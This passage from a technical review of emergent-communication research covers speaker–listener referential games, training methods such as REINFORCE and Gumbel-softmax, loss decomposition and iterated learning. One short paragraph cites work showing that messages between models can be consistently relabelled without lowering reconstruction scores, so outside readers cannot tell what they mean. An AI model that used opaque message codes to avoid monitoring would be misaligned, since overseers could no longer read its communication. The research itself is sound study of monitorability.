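| {0, 11} and {1, 10} | 75 | 25.25 |
| {0} and {1, 10, 11} | 69 | about 15.2 |

For discrimination, only the sizes of the groups of objects that share a message matter. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that with two candidates, an optimal speaker minimises Σ P(m)², the sum of the squared probabilities of the messages. If the number of messages is finite, any language that uses them all equally often is optimal, even if the objects in each group are unrelated. An optimal discrimination language may therefore not be semantically consistent. An optimal reconstruction speaker instead minimises the spread of the objects within each message, which is also the aim of k-means clustering, so every optimal reconstruction language is semantically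 consistent.

Both proofs assume a listener that can compute any function of what it receives, and treat distance between inputs as a measure of difference in meaning, which is doubtful for raw pixels. The reconstruction proof also assumes that the speaker can produce at least one semantically consistent language. In the discrimination game, the speaker sees only the target, and the candidates are independent draws. The discrimination result still holds if the listener scores each candidate separately, as the 2017 listener did.

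The reconstruction proof depends on the listener getting credit for near misses. Many papers use "reconstruction" for a game in which the listener assigns a probability to every possible object and is scored only on the probability it gives the exact target. Ben Zion and colleagues showed that the best languages in that game maximise mutual information, which does not depend on the distance between objects. In the example, a listener that had to name the exact position would be right half the time under any of the three even groupings.

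The theory doesn't fully explain the 2017 games, where the speaker saw both photographs and the distractor always showed a different concept. Ben Zion and colleagues also analysed a game in which the distractor never has the same label as the target, but the speaker still sees only the target. The best languages in that game use the messages evenly and avoid using one message for objects with different labels. Suppose 0 and 1 have the label "low", and 10 and 11 have the label "high". Players now win every round with the language that groups 0 with 1, and still win 75 per cent with the one that groups 0 with 11. A speaker that saw only the target in the 2017 games would therefore have had a reason to give all photographs of a beaver the same symbol, but no reason to group beavers with other mammals.

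Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that reconstruction scores stay the same if one consistently relabels all the messages and the listener undoes the relabelling. One therefore can't tell from a high score what a message means to an outside reader.

### Theory and practice

Ben Zion and colleagues trained players on two sets of images, one of simple drawings of a single coloured shape and the other of handwritten digits. Messages had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, which allows 10,000 messages. The discrimination game had 40 distractors. To compare the languages, they measured the spread of the images that shared a message, then measured it again after shuffling which images went with which message. They also tested every language on discrimination. Listeners trained on reconstruction chose the candidate closest to their reconstruction.

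| Images | Game used in training | Messages used | Discrimination success (%) | Spread within messages | Spread after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Reconstruction | 307 | 32 | 1,334 | 2,555 |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 252 | 62 | 2,280 | 2,794 |
| Digits | Reconstruction | 2,524 | 88 | 372 | 1,030 |
| Digits | Discrimination | 402 | 79 | 1,226 | 1,785 |
| Digits | Discrimination, distractors always other digits | 287 | 87 | 1,382 | 1,822 |

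As the theory predicts, reconstruction led to much more consistent languages than ordinary discrimination. For shapes, the spread was 48 per cent lower than after shuffling, compared with 18 per cent for discrimination. For digits, it was 64 per cent lower, compared with 31 per cent. Reconstruction players also used nearly every message for images of a single digit, although they were never given digit labels. On shapes, however, the discrimination players won almost twice as many rounds, so judging the languages by communicative success would have favoured the less meaningful one.

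The discrimination languages were still better than shuffled ones. The theorem shows only that an optimal language can be arbitrary, and training does not have to produce an arbitrary one. Because a network uses the same weights for every image, it probably tends to send the same message for images that look alike.

The discrimination players used fewer messages than the reconstruction players on both sets of images, and only about a sixth as many on digits. This result went against the theory, because discrimination rewards a speaker for spreading its images over as many messages as possible. Ben Zion and colleagues didn't explain it, but they noted that real networks can't compute every function and that training with discrete messages is imperfect.

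### Altered views of the same image

If players succeed by reporting low-level details, one remedy is to make those details unreliable. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this in 2017 by showing the players different photographs of the same concept, but someone has to label the photographs. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, avoided the need for labels by randomly cropping, blurring and changing the colours of each image, separately for the speaker and the listener. Researchers had already used this technique, known as data augmentation, to train vision networks without labels.

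Their players learned to see from scratch on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The speaker saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the listener chose among 128 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time. For the noise test they used images made entirely of random pixels. Some pairs of players shared one vision network, and in others each player had its own.

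| Training | Vision network | Success on new photographs (%) | Success on new categories (%) | Success on noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | separate | 91.2 | 90.8 | 43.4 |
| Unaltered images | shared | 92.8 | 92.7 | 84.7 |
| Altered images | separate | 81.5 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
| Altered images | shared | 82.2 | 73.7 | 0.8 |

With altered images, the players' success on noise fell to chance. It also fell by about 10 points on new photographs and about 19 points on photographs from 80 categories not seen in training.

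Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with ImageNet's category labels, because failure on noise doesn't prove that symbols stand for concepts. Players that shared a vision network and saw unaltered images won 92.8 per cent of rounds, but their symbols had no significant relation to the categories. For players with separate networks, altering the images raised the mutual information between symbols and categories from 0.50 to 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clustering the features of SimCLR, a leading method for training vision networks without labels, gave 0.59.

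The difference was much larger in the players' internal representations. Dessì and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from the speaker's visual features alone. The classifier was right at least 59 per cent of the time if the speaker had trained on altered images, and less than 5 per cent of the time otherwise.

English often has no single word for these concepts. Some common symbols seemed to mean birds on branches, dogs indoors, or things that glow in the dark. Such groupings helped with new categories, since a symbol for glowing things can also describe a glowing object from an unfamiliar category.

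*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (Mihai and Hare, 2021) reports a weaker version of the same result, using small pictures from ten classes, 128 candidates and messages of up to five symbols. The listener ranks the candidates by how well they fit the message, so if the message conveys the object's class, other pictures of that class should rank high. For players that learned to see from scratch, separate alterations raised the number of pictures of the target's class in the listener's top five from 1.5 to 2.0 and improved the average rank of pictures of that class from 57 to 42. A code that identified each picture without conveying its class would give an average rank of about 60, and one that fully captured the class would give about 7, so 42 is roughly a third of the way from the first to the second. Communicative success fell from 94 to 72 per cent.

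Adding random noise to the speaker's picture had almost no effect on the ranks. The ranks improved with a change the players could not easily undo, or with a second task. When the speaker's pictures were noisy and rotated, and the speaker also had to work out the rotation, the average rank was 43, nearly as good as with separate alterations.

With either method, the designer decides which properties the players should ignore. Changing the colours at random discourages a code based on brightness, but it also discourages words like "red", which people find useful.

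### Reading the messages

Researchers have also tried to directly interpret messages in these languages. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) applied machine-translation methods that don't need examples of matching sentences. They found that a greater variety of meanings in the game made the language easier to translate.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) automates a kind of analysis that researchers had mostly done by hand. Its algorithm takes all the messages for images that share a property, such as two filled shapes, and finds the positions where the symbol is always the same. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in every message of the language. The remaining positions and their symbols form a rule that links a pattern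 of symbols to the property.

They applied it to ten speakers that had trained with ten listeners on drawings of two shapes, with one to the right of, above or diagonally above the other. In one set of runs the messages had ten positions, but seven never varied. The other three followed six rules. For example, the sequence 10-10-10 appeared when both shapes were filled but different, and a 12 appeared in the first of these positions when both were empty circles. No rule involved the position of one shape relative to the other, which may help explain why the listeners found the target in only 24 per cent of games.

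The algorithm can find only properties that a person has already listed and labelled. It also misses patterns that have exceptions, unless the exceptions are rare messages that the researchers filter out beforehand, and it struggles when a message is a single unit with no meaningful parts. In games with photographs of people, animals and round objects, the players won about 95 per cent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. One speaker seemed to use a whole string of symbols for the single concept "skateboarding".

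Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, avoided lists of human concepts by turning messages back into pictures. They trained players on COCO photographs in games with 128 candidates, then trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce each photograph from the speaker's message. For 5,000 photographs that neither the players nor the generator had trained on, they measured how similar the generated picture was to the original. An arbitrary code would do badly on this test, because the generator would have no basis for turning a new message into the right picture.

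Pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the players' messages scored 0.247 on a similarity scale based on DINOv2, compared with 0.022 for random symbols and 0.438 for captions written by people. The players' messages thus scored a little over halfway between random symbols and human captions, even though Stable Diffusion had already trained on English text but had to learn the players' language from scratch.

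Omoto and Taniguchi also compared their image method with translating the messages into English. Each method was used to pick which of two photographs was more similar to a third. When the captions of the two were about equally similar to the caption of the third, the translation method was right 55 per cent of the time, close to chance, and the image method 63 per cent. The messages apparently convey some information that the captions lack.

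A generated picture can resemble the original because it shows the same kind of object or because it has the same layout or texture. Omoto and Taniguchi's scores don't separate these kinds of resemblance, and they name doing so as a next step. The speaker and listener also received images through DINOv2, a network that had already learned to tell objects apart, so part of the visual content in the messages may come from its training rather than from the game.

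## Why is learning to speak harder than learning to listen?

After each round, the experimenter can tell the listener which candidate was the target, but can't tell the speaker which message it should have sent, because whether a message is right depends on how the listener interprets it. For example, "4 1" is a good message for the small red square only if the listener interprets it that way. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) therefore describe the listener's task as supervised learning, in which the learner gets the correct answers, and the speaker's as reinforcement learning, in which it gets only a reward for what it tried.

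Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient. The designer defines a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly, and the gradient describes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the loss through every step of the network's arithmetic.

This works well for the listener. Suppose it receives "4 1" and gives each of the four candidates a probability of 0.25. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the target. To reduce it, training raises the target's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other candidate's score in proportion to its own probability. The score of the target, the small red square, goes up by 0.75 and the other three go down by 0.25 each, all multiplied by a small learning rate. The listener gets this correction in every round, even when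 it points to the wrong object.

Backpropagation can't get past the point where the speaker picks a symbol at random. If the probability of symbol 4 rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the speaker will usually send the same symbol as before, so the loss doesn't change. Occasionally the symbol switches and the loss jumps. Neither case gives a useful gradient. The speaker also sees only the listener's response to the message it sent. With ten symbols and messages of length three, it learns nothing directly about the other 999 possible messages.

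Each player also keeps changing while the other learns. Suppose the speaker tries symbol 7 for a blue circle, and the round fails only because the listener hasn't yet learned what 7 means. If the speaker then sends 7 less often, the listener gets fewer chances to learn it. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, gave the listener's constant adaptation as one reason why reinforcement learning is hard for the speaker. The listener has a milder version of this problem. When the speaker's habits change, the listener's old examples become misleading, but every new round comes with the correct answer.

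In 2017, Lazaridou and colleagues trained both the speaker and the listener with REINFORCE, so the listener learned only whether its guess was right. With two candidates, the listener loses little information this way, because a wrong guess reveals that the target was the other one, but with 128 candidates a wrong guess rules out only one.

### Learning from one symbol at a time

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, lets the speaker estimate a gradient from the one message it sent. Suppose the speaker gives each symbol m a probability π(m) for the current target, and R(m) is the reward it gets for sending m. Its expected reward is:

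J = Σₘ π(m) R(m)

R(m) depends on the listener and not on the speaker's weights, so a change in those weights affects J only through the probabilities:

∇J = Σₘ R(m) ∇π(m)

Computing this sum would require the reward for every symbol, and the speaker has tried only one. But the gradient of log π(m) is ∇π(m)/π(m), so π(m) ∇log π(m) can replace ∇π(m):

∇J = Σₘ π(m) R(m) ∇log π(m)

The sum is now an average over the symbols the speaker sends, weighted by how often it sends them. The speaker can therefore send one symbol, observe the reward, and estimate the sum as R(m) ∇log π(m). A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average.

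The estimates become less noisy if one first subtracts a baseline b, a typical reward, from R(m). This doesn't change the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the baseline's total contribution is b ∇Σₘ π(m) = b ∇1 = 0. If the network turns a score for each symbol into probabilities in the usual way, the steps on the scores are:

- symbol sent: (R − b)(1 − π(m))
- any other symbol j: −(R − b) π(j)

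For example, a speaker might send one of two symbols, A or B, each with probability 0.5, and use a baseline of 0.5. After a success, the score of the symbol it sent changes by (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = +0.25. After a failure, it changes by (0 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = −0.25. The other symbol's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If the listener always interprets A correctly and B incorrectly, sending A succeeds and raises A's score by 0.25. Sending B fails, which lowers B's score by 0.25 and raises A's by the same amount. Without the baseline, A's score would rise by 0.5 after the speaker sends A and by nothing after it sends B. The average gain would still be 0.25, but each update would depend on which symbol the speaker happened to send.

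The baseline can't remove all the randomness from the speaker's reward. Early in training, the listener guesses, so the reward goes up and down by chance. With longer messages, the speaker also gets only one reward for the whole sequence, which doesn't show which symbols helped.

A speaker may also settle on a few symbols too early and stop trying the rest. To prevent this, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) added an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over many choices. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) found that a small bonus was crucial for training, but that a large one stopped the players from communicating.

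Some researchers do without the baseline. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* uses a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts nothing from it, so the speaker doesn't change after a failure. The researchers intend this, since they treat the speaker's choice of symbol as valid and leave the listener, which finds out the right answer, to adapt to it. In the urn model of Lewis's game, the players also changed nothing after a failure, but the listener never found out the right answer.

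Many later experiments train the listener with backpropagation and the speaker with REINFORCE. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a widely used software toolkit for these games, includes this "hybrid" method as an option. In preliminary tests for *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), the hybrid converged faster and more stably than using REINFORCE for both players or the main alternative, Gumbel-softmax.

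### Sending a blend of symbols

REINFORCE uses no information about the listener except the reward. But in a simulation the experimenter has access to the listener's whole network, and Havrylov and Titov argued that REINFORCE wastes this information.

The listener receives each symbol as a list with a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 everywhere else. It can also compute on a blend, such as 0.7 of one symbol and 0.3 of another, so backpropagation through the listener can estimate how the loss would respond to a little more of any symbol, including those the speaker didn't send. The speaker can use this estimate only if its message varies smoothly with its probabilities.

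Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, supplied one. They started from a known way to sample a symbol. For each symbol i, one draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, computes the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and adds it to log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the symbol's probability. The symbol with the highest total wins, and each symbol wins with exactly its own probability. This moves the randomness into the noise, but picking the highest total is still an abrupt choice. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth one:

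yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The list of y values is the blend, and the temperature τ controls how close it comes to a single symbol. Suppose two symbols have equal probability and the first has drawn noise 0.7 higher than the second:

| Temperature τ | Blend | Change in y₁ per unit of log p₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.009 |

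At 0.1 the message is almost a real symbol, but the speaker gets almost no gradient. If the two totals were equal, the gradient would be 2.5. Low temperatures therefore give gradients that are usually tiny and occasionally huge, while high temperatures give steadier gradients but a message that looks little like a symbol. Jang and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh independently proposed the same method in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) and didn't find it important to lower the temperature.

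A blend of symbols can carry far more information than a single symbol, because the speaker can use the exact proportions as a code. Players can come to depend on this extra information in training and then lose it in testing, when the speaker must send real symbols. In Havrylov and Titov's experiments, communicative success dropped by up to 20 per cent.

The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax avoids this drop. The speaker sends only the symbol with the largest share of the blend, so the listener always receives real symbols. Backpropagation then computes the speaker's gradient as if the speaker had sent the blend. This biases the gradient, because a small change that would improve the blend need not improve the choice of a single symbol.

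Jang and colleagues tested the methods on a task with no speaker or listener, in which a network with discrete internal units had to fill in the bottom half of a handwritten digit. When each unit could take one of ten values, the loss was 73.1 for REINFORCE, 59.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 for plain Gumbel-softmax.

### Havrylov and Titov's comparison

Havrylov and Titov compared the methods in a referential game with COCO photographs, using more than 74,000 for training and more than 40,000 others for testing. The speaker saw only the target, which the listener had to pick from 128 candidates. Messages could contain up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allowed about 10⁵⁶ different messages of the maximum length. The listener learned by backpropagation in every run, so only the speaker's training method varied. To make the comparison fair to REINFORCE, Havrylov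 and Titov searched for a good learning rate, used a running average of the reward as the baseline, and scaled the updates to keep them stable.

REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and its players communicated less successfully at every maximum message length except a single symbol, where they did better. Havrylov and Titov speculated that in this easier setting an unbiased gradient matters more than a low-variance one.

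Allowing longer messages made straight-through training faster, even though it greatly increased the number of possible messages. The researchers had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that a longer message gives the speaker more ways to make a partly useful distinction, and straight-through training gives the speaker a separate gradient for each symbol. With REINFORCE, there was no clear relation between maximum length and training time.

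They also checked how much harm the bias did by moving the weights slightly forwards and backwards along the straight-through direction and measuring the change in the loss. After the first 400 updates, the loss decreased along that direction more than 99 per cent of the time. Under certain conditions on the learning rate, such a method still reaches a point where the true gradient is zero, though the language at that point may not be the best one.

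The messages had some structure. Among messages of up to five symbols, those that began with symbol 5747 described pictures of animals, and those that began with 5747 5747 7125 described a particular type of bear. Symbol 5747 had no obvious meaning in third place. Havrylov and Titov called this a hierarchical code, in which each symbol narrows down what the earlier ones conveyed. They based this on inspecting a small sample of pictures by eye.

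### How researchers train speakers now

Researchers often use Gumbel-softmax to train small networks that start without a language. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* uses it to train the speaker and listener together. Omoto and Taniguchi used the straight-through version for a speaker that sends eight symbols at once from a vocabulary of 256, and lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 over the first 30,000 steps.

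A newer alternative is quantisation, in which the speaker's network produces a list of continuous numbers and replaces it with an entry from a learned table, or codebook. The entry's position in the table serves as the symbol. The speaker in *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) works this way, and plays against itself before it is paired with a listener. *CtD* (2026) uses both Gumbel-softmax and quantisation as baselines for a new training method.

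REINFORCE and related methods remain common where researchers want to keep the players separate or where the speaker already knows words. Gumbel-softmax gives the speaker a gradient computed inside the listener's network, which people in conversation don't get. For this reason, Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, questioned how much such methods can reveal about human language. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* studies agents that play both roles and lets them share only symbols and feedback. Its listener still learns the target after a failure, which is more help than listeners get in many real conversations.

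Speakers that start the game knowing words have usually learned them by supervision. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), players learn colour names from examples and then train on the game with REINFORCE. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener assigned to the target, so a near miss scores higher than a complete misunderstanding. The speaker in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) begins as Molmo, a model trained on pictures and text. Its training combines a similar reward rule with an entropy bonus and a penalty for drifting from the original model.

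The largest speakers of this kind are language models. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, trained one model to describe another model's internal numbers in English, and a second model to recover the numbers from the description. Denamganaï treats this as a reconstruction game. Reinforcement learning starts only after both models have trained on explanations that another language model wrote, so the speaker doesn't have to find a usable language by chance.

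### Does the method change the language?

The most direct comparison comes from Kharitonov and colleagues' work on entropy. In their main game, the speaker saw an eight-bit number, and the listener saw some of the bits and had to produce all eight. If the listener already had three bits, the speaker needed to send only the other five, but its vocabulary of 1,024 symbols allowed it to send all eight.

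More than half of the runs succeeded with Gumbel-softmax and with the hybrid each, but only about 20 per cent did when both players were trained with REINFORCE. Part of this gap may come from the feedback, because those players were rewarded only if every bit was right, whereas the others got partial credit. In the successful runs, all three methods produced messages that carried little more information than the listener lacked.

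Kharitonov and colleagues think this also explains why the 2017 players didn't name categories. Naming one of about 500 categories takes about nine bits, far more than the players needed to win.

The temperature mattered more than the choice of method, and lower temperatures led to messages closer to the minimum. In another game, the players had to classify pairs of handwritten digits whose training labels had all been shuffled, so they could succeed only by memorising the examples. At a temperature of 10 they reached 80 per cent accuracy on the training pictures after 200 passes through the data, but at a temperature of 1 they stayed well below 20 per cent. A blend at high temperature evidently let through much more information during training.

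Havrylov and Titov did find a difference between methods. As messages got longer, their straight-through speaker spread its probabilities over more alternatives faster than their REINFORCE speaker did. They inferred that the straight-through language had many paraphrases for the same content. This is compatible with the result on entropy, because Kharitonov and colleagues tested speakers that always sent their most likely symbol, which removes paraphrases that come from random choice.

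Ordinary training settings can also affect the language. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games*, trained players with the straight-through method and varied the batch size, the number of rounds that contribute to each update. Smaller batches gave languages with higher topographic similarity when the objects were lists of features, but the effect was less clear with images. Every run used the same 480,000 training examples, so smaller batches also meant more updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

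## How does the listener shape the speaker's language?

A speaker learns only from how its listener responds, so the listener's training affects the speaker's language. In 2022, Rita and colleagues explained this effect by splitting the players' shared loss into two parts. The first measures how ambiguous the speaker's messages are, and the second measures how far the listener falls short of the best possible interpretation of them. They found that under the usual training the listener memorises its examples, which makes the speaker's language worse.

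### Splitting the loss

In their reconstruction game, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives the true object. Let p(x) be how often object x appears, π(m|x) the probability that the speaker sends message m for it, and ρ(x|m) the probability that the listener gives x after receiving m. Summed over all objects and messages, the average loss is:

L = −Σ p(x) π(m|x) log ρ(x|m)

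For any fixed speaker, Bayes' rule gives the ideal listener. Its probability for x is the chance that x appears and the speaker sends m, divided by the chance that the speaker sends m for any object:

ρ*(x|m) = p(x) π(m|x) / Σₓ′ p(x′) π(m|x′)

Since log ρ = log ρ* − log(ρ*/ρ), the loss becomes:

L = −Σ p(x) π(m|x) log ρ*(x|m) + Σ p(x) π(m|x) log [ρ*(x|m) / ρ(x|m)]

The first sum is the conditional entropy H(X|M), the uncertainty about the object that remains once one knows the message. In the second sum, p(x) π(m|x) equals P(m) ρ*(x|m). That makes it an average, over messages, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match:

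L = H(X|M) + Σₘ P(m) D(ρ*(·|m) ‖ ρ(·|m))

Rita and colleagues call these the information loss and the co-adaptation loss.

Suppose there are four equally likely objects, and the speaker sends A for the red circle and the red square, and B for the blue circle and the blue square. The ideal listener gives each of the two possible objects a probability of 0.5, so the information loss is 1 bit. If the real listener instead gives 0.9 to the circle and 0.1 to the square for either message, the co-adaptation loss is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits, and the total loss is about 1.74 bits. Further training of the listener can remove at most the 0.74 bits of co-adaptation loss. Only the speaker can remove the remaining 1 bit, by sending different messages for the circle and the square of the same color.

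The listener's probabilities don't appear in the information loss, H(X|M), so the listener learns only from the co-adaptation loss. The speaker's probabilities appear in both losses, so it learns from both. If the listener happens to interpret an unused symbol C as "red square", for example, the speaker can lower both losses by sending C for the red square. But if the listener is already ideal for the current language, the co-adaptation loss is at its minimum of zero and a slight change in the speaker's weights barely affects it, so the speaker's only incentive is to be unambiguous.

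The information loss doesn't favour any particular kind of unambiguous language. Of the 24 ways to assign the messages aa, ab, ba and bb to four objects, only eight are fully compositional, but the information loss is zero for all 24. If any part of the loss favours those eight, it must be the co-adaptation loss.

The split also holds for discrimination games, where the information loss is the uncertainty that remains once one knows both the message and the candidates. It holds for other rewards too, though the ideal listener may change. If the players above got 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the listener with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would be right half the time. No listener could do better with that code, so this listener's co-adaptation loss would be zero. When the speaker and listener train on different rewards, as in many experiments that combine REINFORCE with backpropagation,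 the speaker's loss has an extra term for the difference between their ideal listeners.

### Overfitting to a partner

Rita and colleagues measured the two losses in a game with a million possible objects, each with six attributes that had ten possible values. The players trained on only 4,000 of the objects. Messages had up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, so there were far more possible messages than objects.

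To estimate the information loss, the researchers froze the speaker and trained a new listener, called a probe, on its messages until the probe stopped improving. The probe approximates the ideal listener, so its loss is approximately the information loss. Subtracting it from the real listener's loss gives the co-adaptation loss.

The information loss soon fell to about zero on the training objects and on objects in general, so the speaker gave distinct messages even to objects it had never seen. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The listener had learned what the messages meant for its 4,000 examples, but this didn't carry over to other objects.

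The speaker still needed the co-adaptation loss. When the researchers trained it with only the information loss, generalisation fell by 15 points. Generalisation is the share of attributes that a new listener, trained on the speaker's messages for the 4,000 objects, got right on 1,000 test objects. Random guessing would get 10 per cent right. Because the test always uses a new listener, the score reflects the quality of the language.

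They then tried to stop the listener from memorising. In one set of runs, they replaced the listener with an untrained one after every update of the speaker and trained the replacement for a fixed number of steps. With fewer than 50 steps, the listener learned too little. Between 50 and 250, the players did almost perfectly on both old and new objects, but beyond 250, accuracy on new objects collapsed. In another set of runs, they trained each replacement until it stopped improving on 1,000 objects set aside from training (early stopping). They also kept a single listener and tried standard ways to discourage memorising: dropout, which switches off random parts of the network; weight decay, which penalises large weights; and removing layer normalisation, a component that rescales the network's internal numbers.

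| Listener | Generalisation | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously, as usual | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| With dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Without layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| With weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| With weight decay, without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Replaced after each update, early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
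| Replaced after each update, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

Applying similar methods to the speaker had little effect. Weight decay, the most useful of them, raised generalisation from 0.58 to 0.62 and left topographic similarity at 0.22. When the listener already had weight decay and no layer normalisation, adding weight decay to the speaker changed generalisation from 0.87 to 0.82, which is within the variation between runs.

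An inexperienced listener helps a regular language emerge because it has to infer the meaning of messages it hasn't learned. Suppose the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. A listener that knows "ab" is a red square, "ba" a blue circle and "bb" a blue square can work out that "aa" is a red circle, which it couldn't do with an irregular code. A speaker whose listener is always new therefore earns more reward with a regular code, whereas a listener that has memorised all the messages interprets an irregular code equally well.

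The advantage is real, but it requires a new listener for each update of the speaker. The resulting languages generalise better than one would expect from their topographic similarity of about 0.4, which is far below the 1 of a fully regular code.

Generalisation and structure diverged more with photographs. Rita and colleagues trained players on pictures of faces and on ImageNet, with 1,000 candidates per round. With all the training pictures, early stopping raised communicative success on new pictures only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.97 for faces and from 0.96 to 0.98 for ImageNet. With a hundredth of the training pictures, it raised success from 0.39 to 0.69 for faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 for ImageNet. Topographic similarity hardly changed, going from 0.32 to 0.30 for faces and from 0.17 to 0.20 for ImageNet.

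The researchers concluded that topographic similarity doesn't capture the structure of languages about images. They may be right, because the distances between photographs came from a vision network and may not match the features the players used. But topographic similarity stayed at 0.15, with and without early stopping, even when the researchers calculated distances between face pictures from their labelled attributes instead. The speakers may have generalised without a compositional code.

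### Languages that are easy to teach

Researchers had been replacing listeners for some years before this analysis. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, reasoned that a speaker that has to teach its language repeatedly would settle on one that is easy to learn. Their 32 objects each combined one of eight colours with one of four shapes. Messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the listener chose among five candidates.

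They first checked that structure makes a language easier to learn. They wrote one fully compositional language and made 100 others, with an average topographic similarity of 0.13, by shuffling which message went with which object. New listeners learned the compositional language much faster than the shuffled ones.

They then trained a speaker with 50 listeners in turn, replacing each after 6,000 updates, and compared it with a speaker that kept one listener for all 300,000. Both reached about 97 per cent success. Across 1,000 runs of each kind, average topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. To test ease of teaching, they froze the speaker and trained 30 new listeners on its language. As training went on, the languages became easier to teach when listeners were replaced and harder when they weren't. The same trends appeared with 512 objects.

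The increase of 0.08 is modest, and the average language was still far from regular. But one replacement run produced a language with a topographic similarity of 0.97, in which each colour had its own first symbol. The most structured language from a single listener scored 0.83 and used the same message for a green triangle and a pink one.

Li and Bowling expected a group of listeners to work even better than a single listener, because a group could include beginners and experienced listeners at once. When they gave the speaker ten listeners and replaced one at a time, topographic similarity stayed at about 0.56. When they replaced all ten together, it rose to 0.59, as it had with a single listener.

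They explained this by how much a replacement disrupts the game. With one listener, success fell to 20 per cent after each replacement, which is chance level with five candidates. With ten listeners and one newcomer, it fell only to about 82 per cent. The speaker was trained with an entropy bonus, so when rewards fell sharply, the bonus mattered more relative to them and the speaker tried new messages. It could then replace part of its old code with messages that the new listener learned faster. The speaker's entropy did jump at each replacement with one or two listeners, but not with ten.

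If this explanation is right, the result depends on the training settings. With half the entropy bonus, replacing listeners had no clear effect, so Li and Bowling chose the larger bonus for their main experiments. Pressure to be teachable may therefore not be enough by itself, because the speaker also has to explore enough to find a more teachable language.

### Passing the language to new speakers

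Li and Bowling kept the same speaker throughout. In human societies the speakers change too, and children learn from adults who learned from an earlier generation. Simon Kirby and other researchers who study language evolution have long simulated this with iterated learning, in which each learner picks up a language from a sample of its predecessor's output and then produces the sample for the next. The limited sample is called a bottleneck. A learner has to guess whatever it hasn't seen, so the parts of a language that follow a pattern survive better than the exceptions.

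Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted this to referential games. Their objects had two attributes with eight values each, 64 in all, and each generation began with a new speaker and a new listener. It then went through three phases:

- Learning: the speaker trains on pairs of objects and messages that the previous speaker left behind, and the listener then learns by playing with the new speaker.
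- Interacting: both players play the game and learn from the reward, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
- Transmitting: the speaker produces messages for the objects, and the program saves the pairs for the next generation.

The method depends on stopping the first phase early. When a new speaker learns an irregular language, the topographic similarity of its messages first rises above that of the examples and only later falls back to match it. A partly trained speaker's language is therefore more regular than its teacher's, and this small difference adds up over many generations.

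Ren and colleagues varied how much training the new speaker received in this method and averaged the results over the last ten of 80 generations. Topographic similarity was 0.20 with 100 rounds of training, because the speaker had learned almost nothing from its predecessor. It peaked at 0.94 with 1,500 to 2,000 rounds and dropped to 0.84 with 8,000, because the speaker copied its examples too faithfully.

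They also tested the players on objects held back from training. The table gives communicative success on these objects, in per cent.

| Players replaced in each generation | 8 objects held back | 16 held back | 32 held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| Listener only | 9.4 | 15.2 | 11.6 |
| Speaker only | 59.8 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
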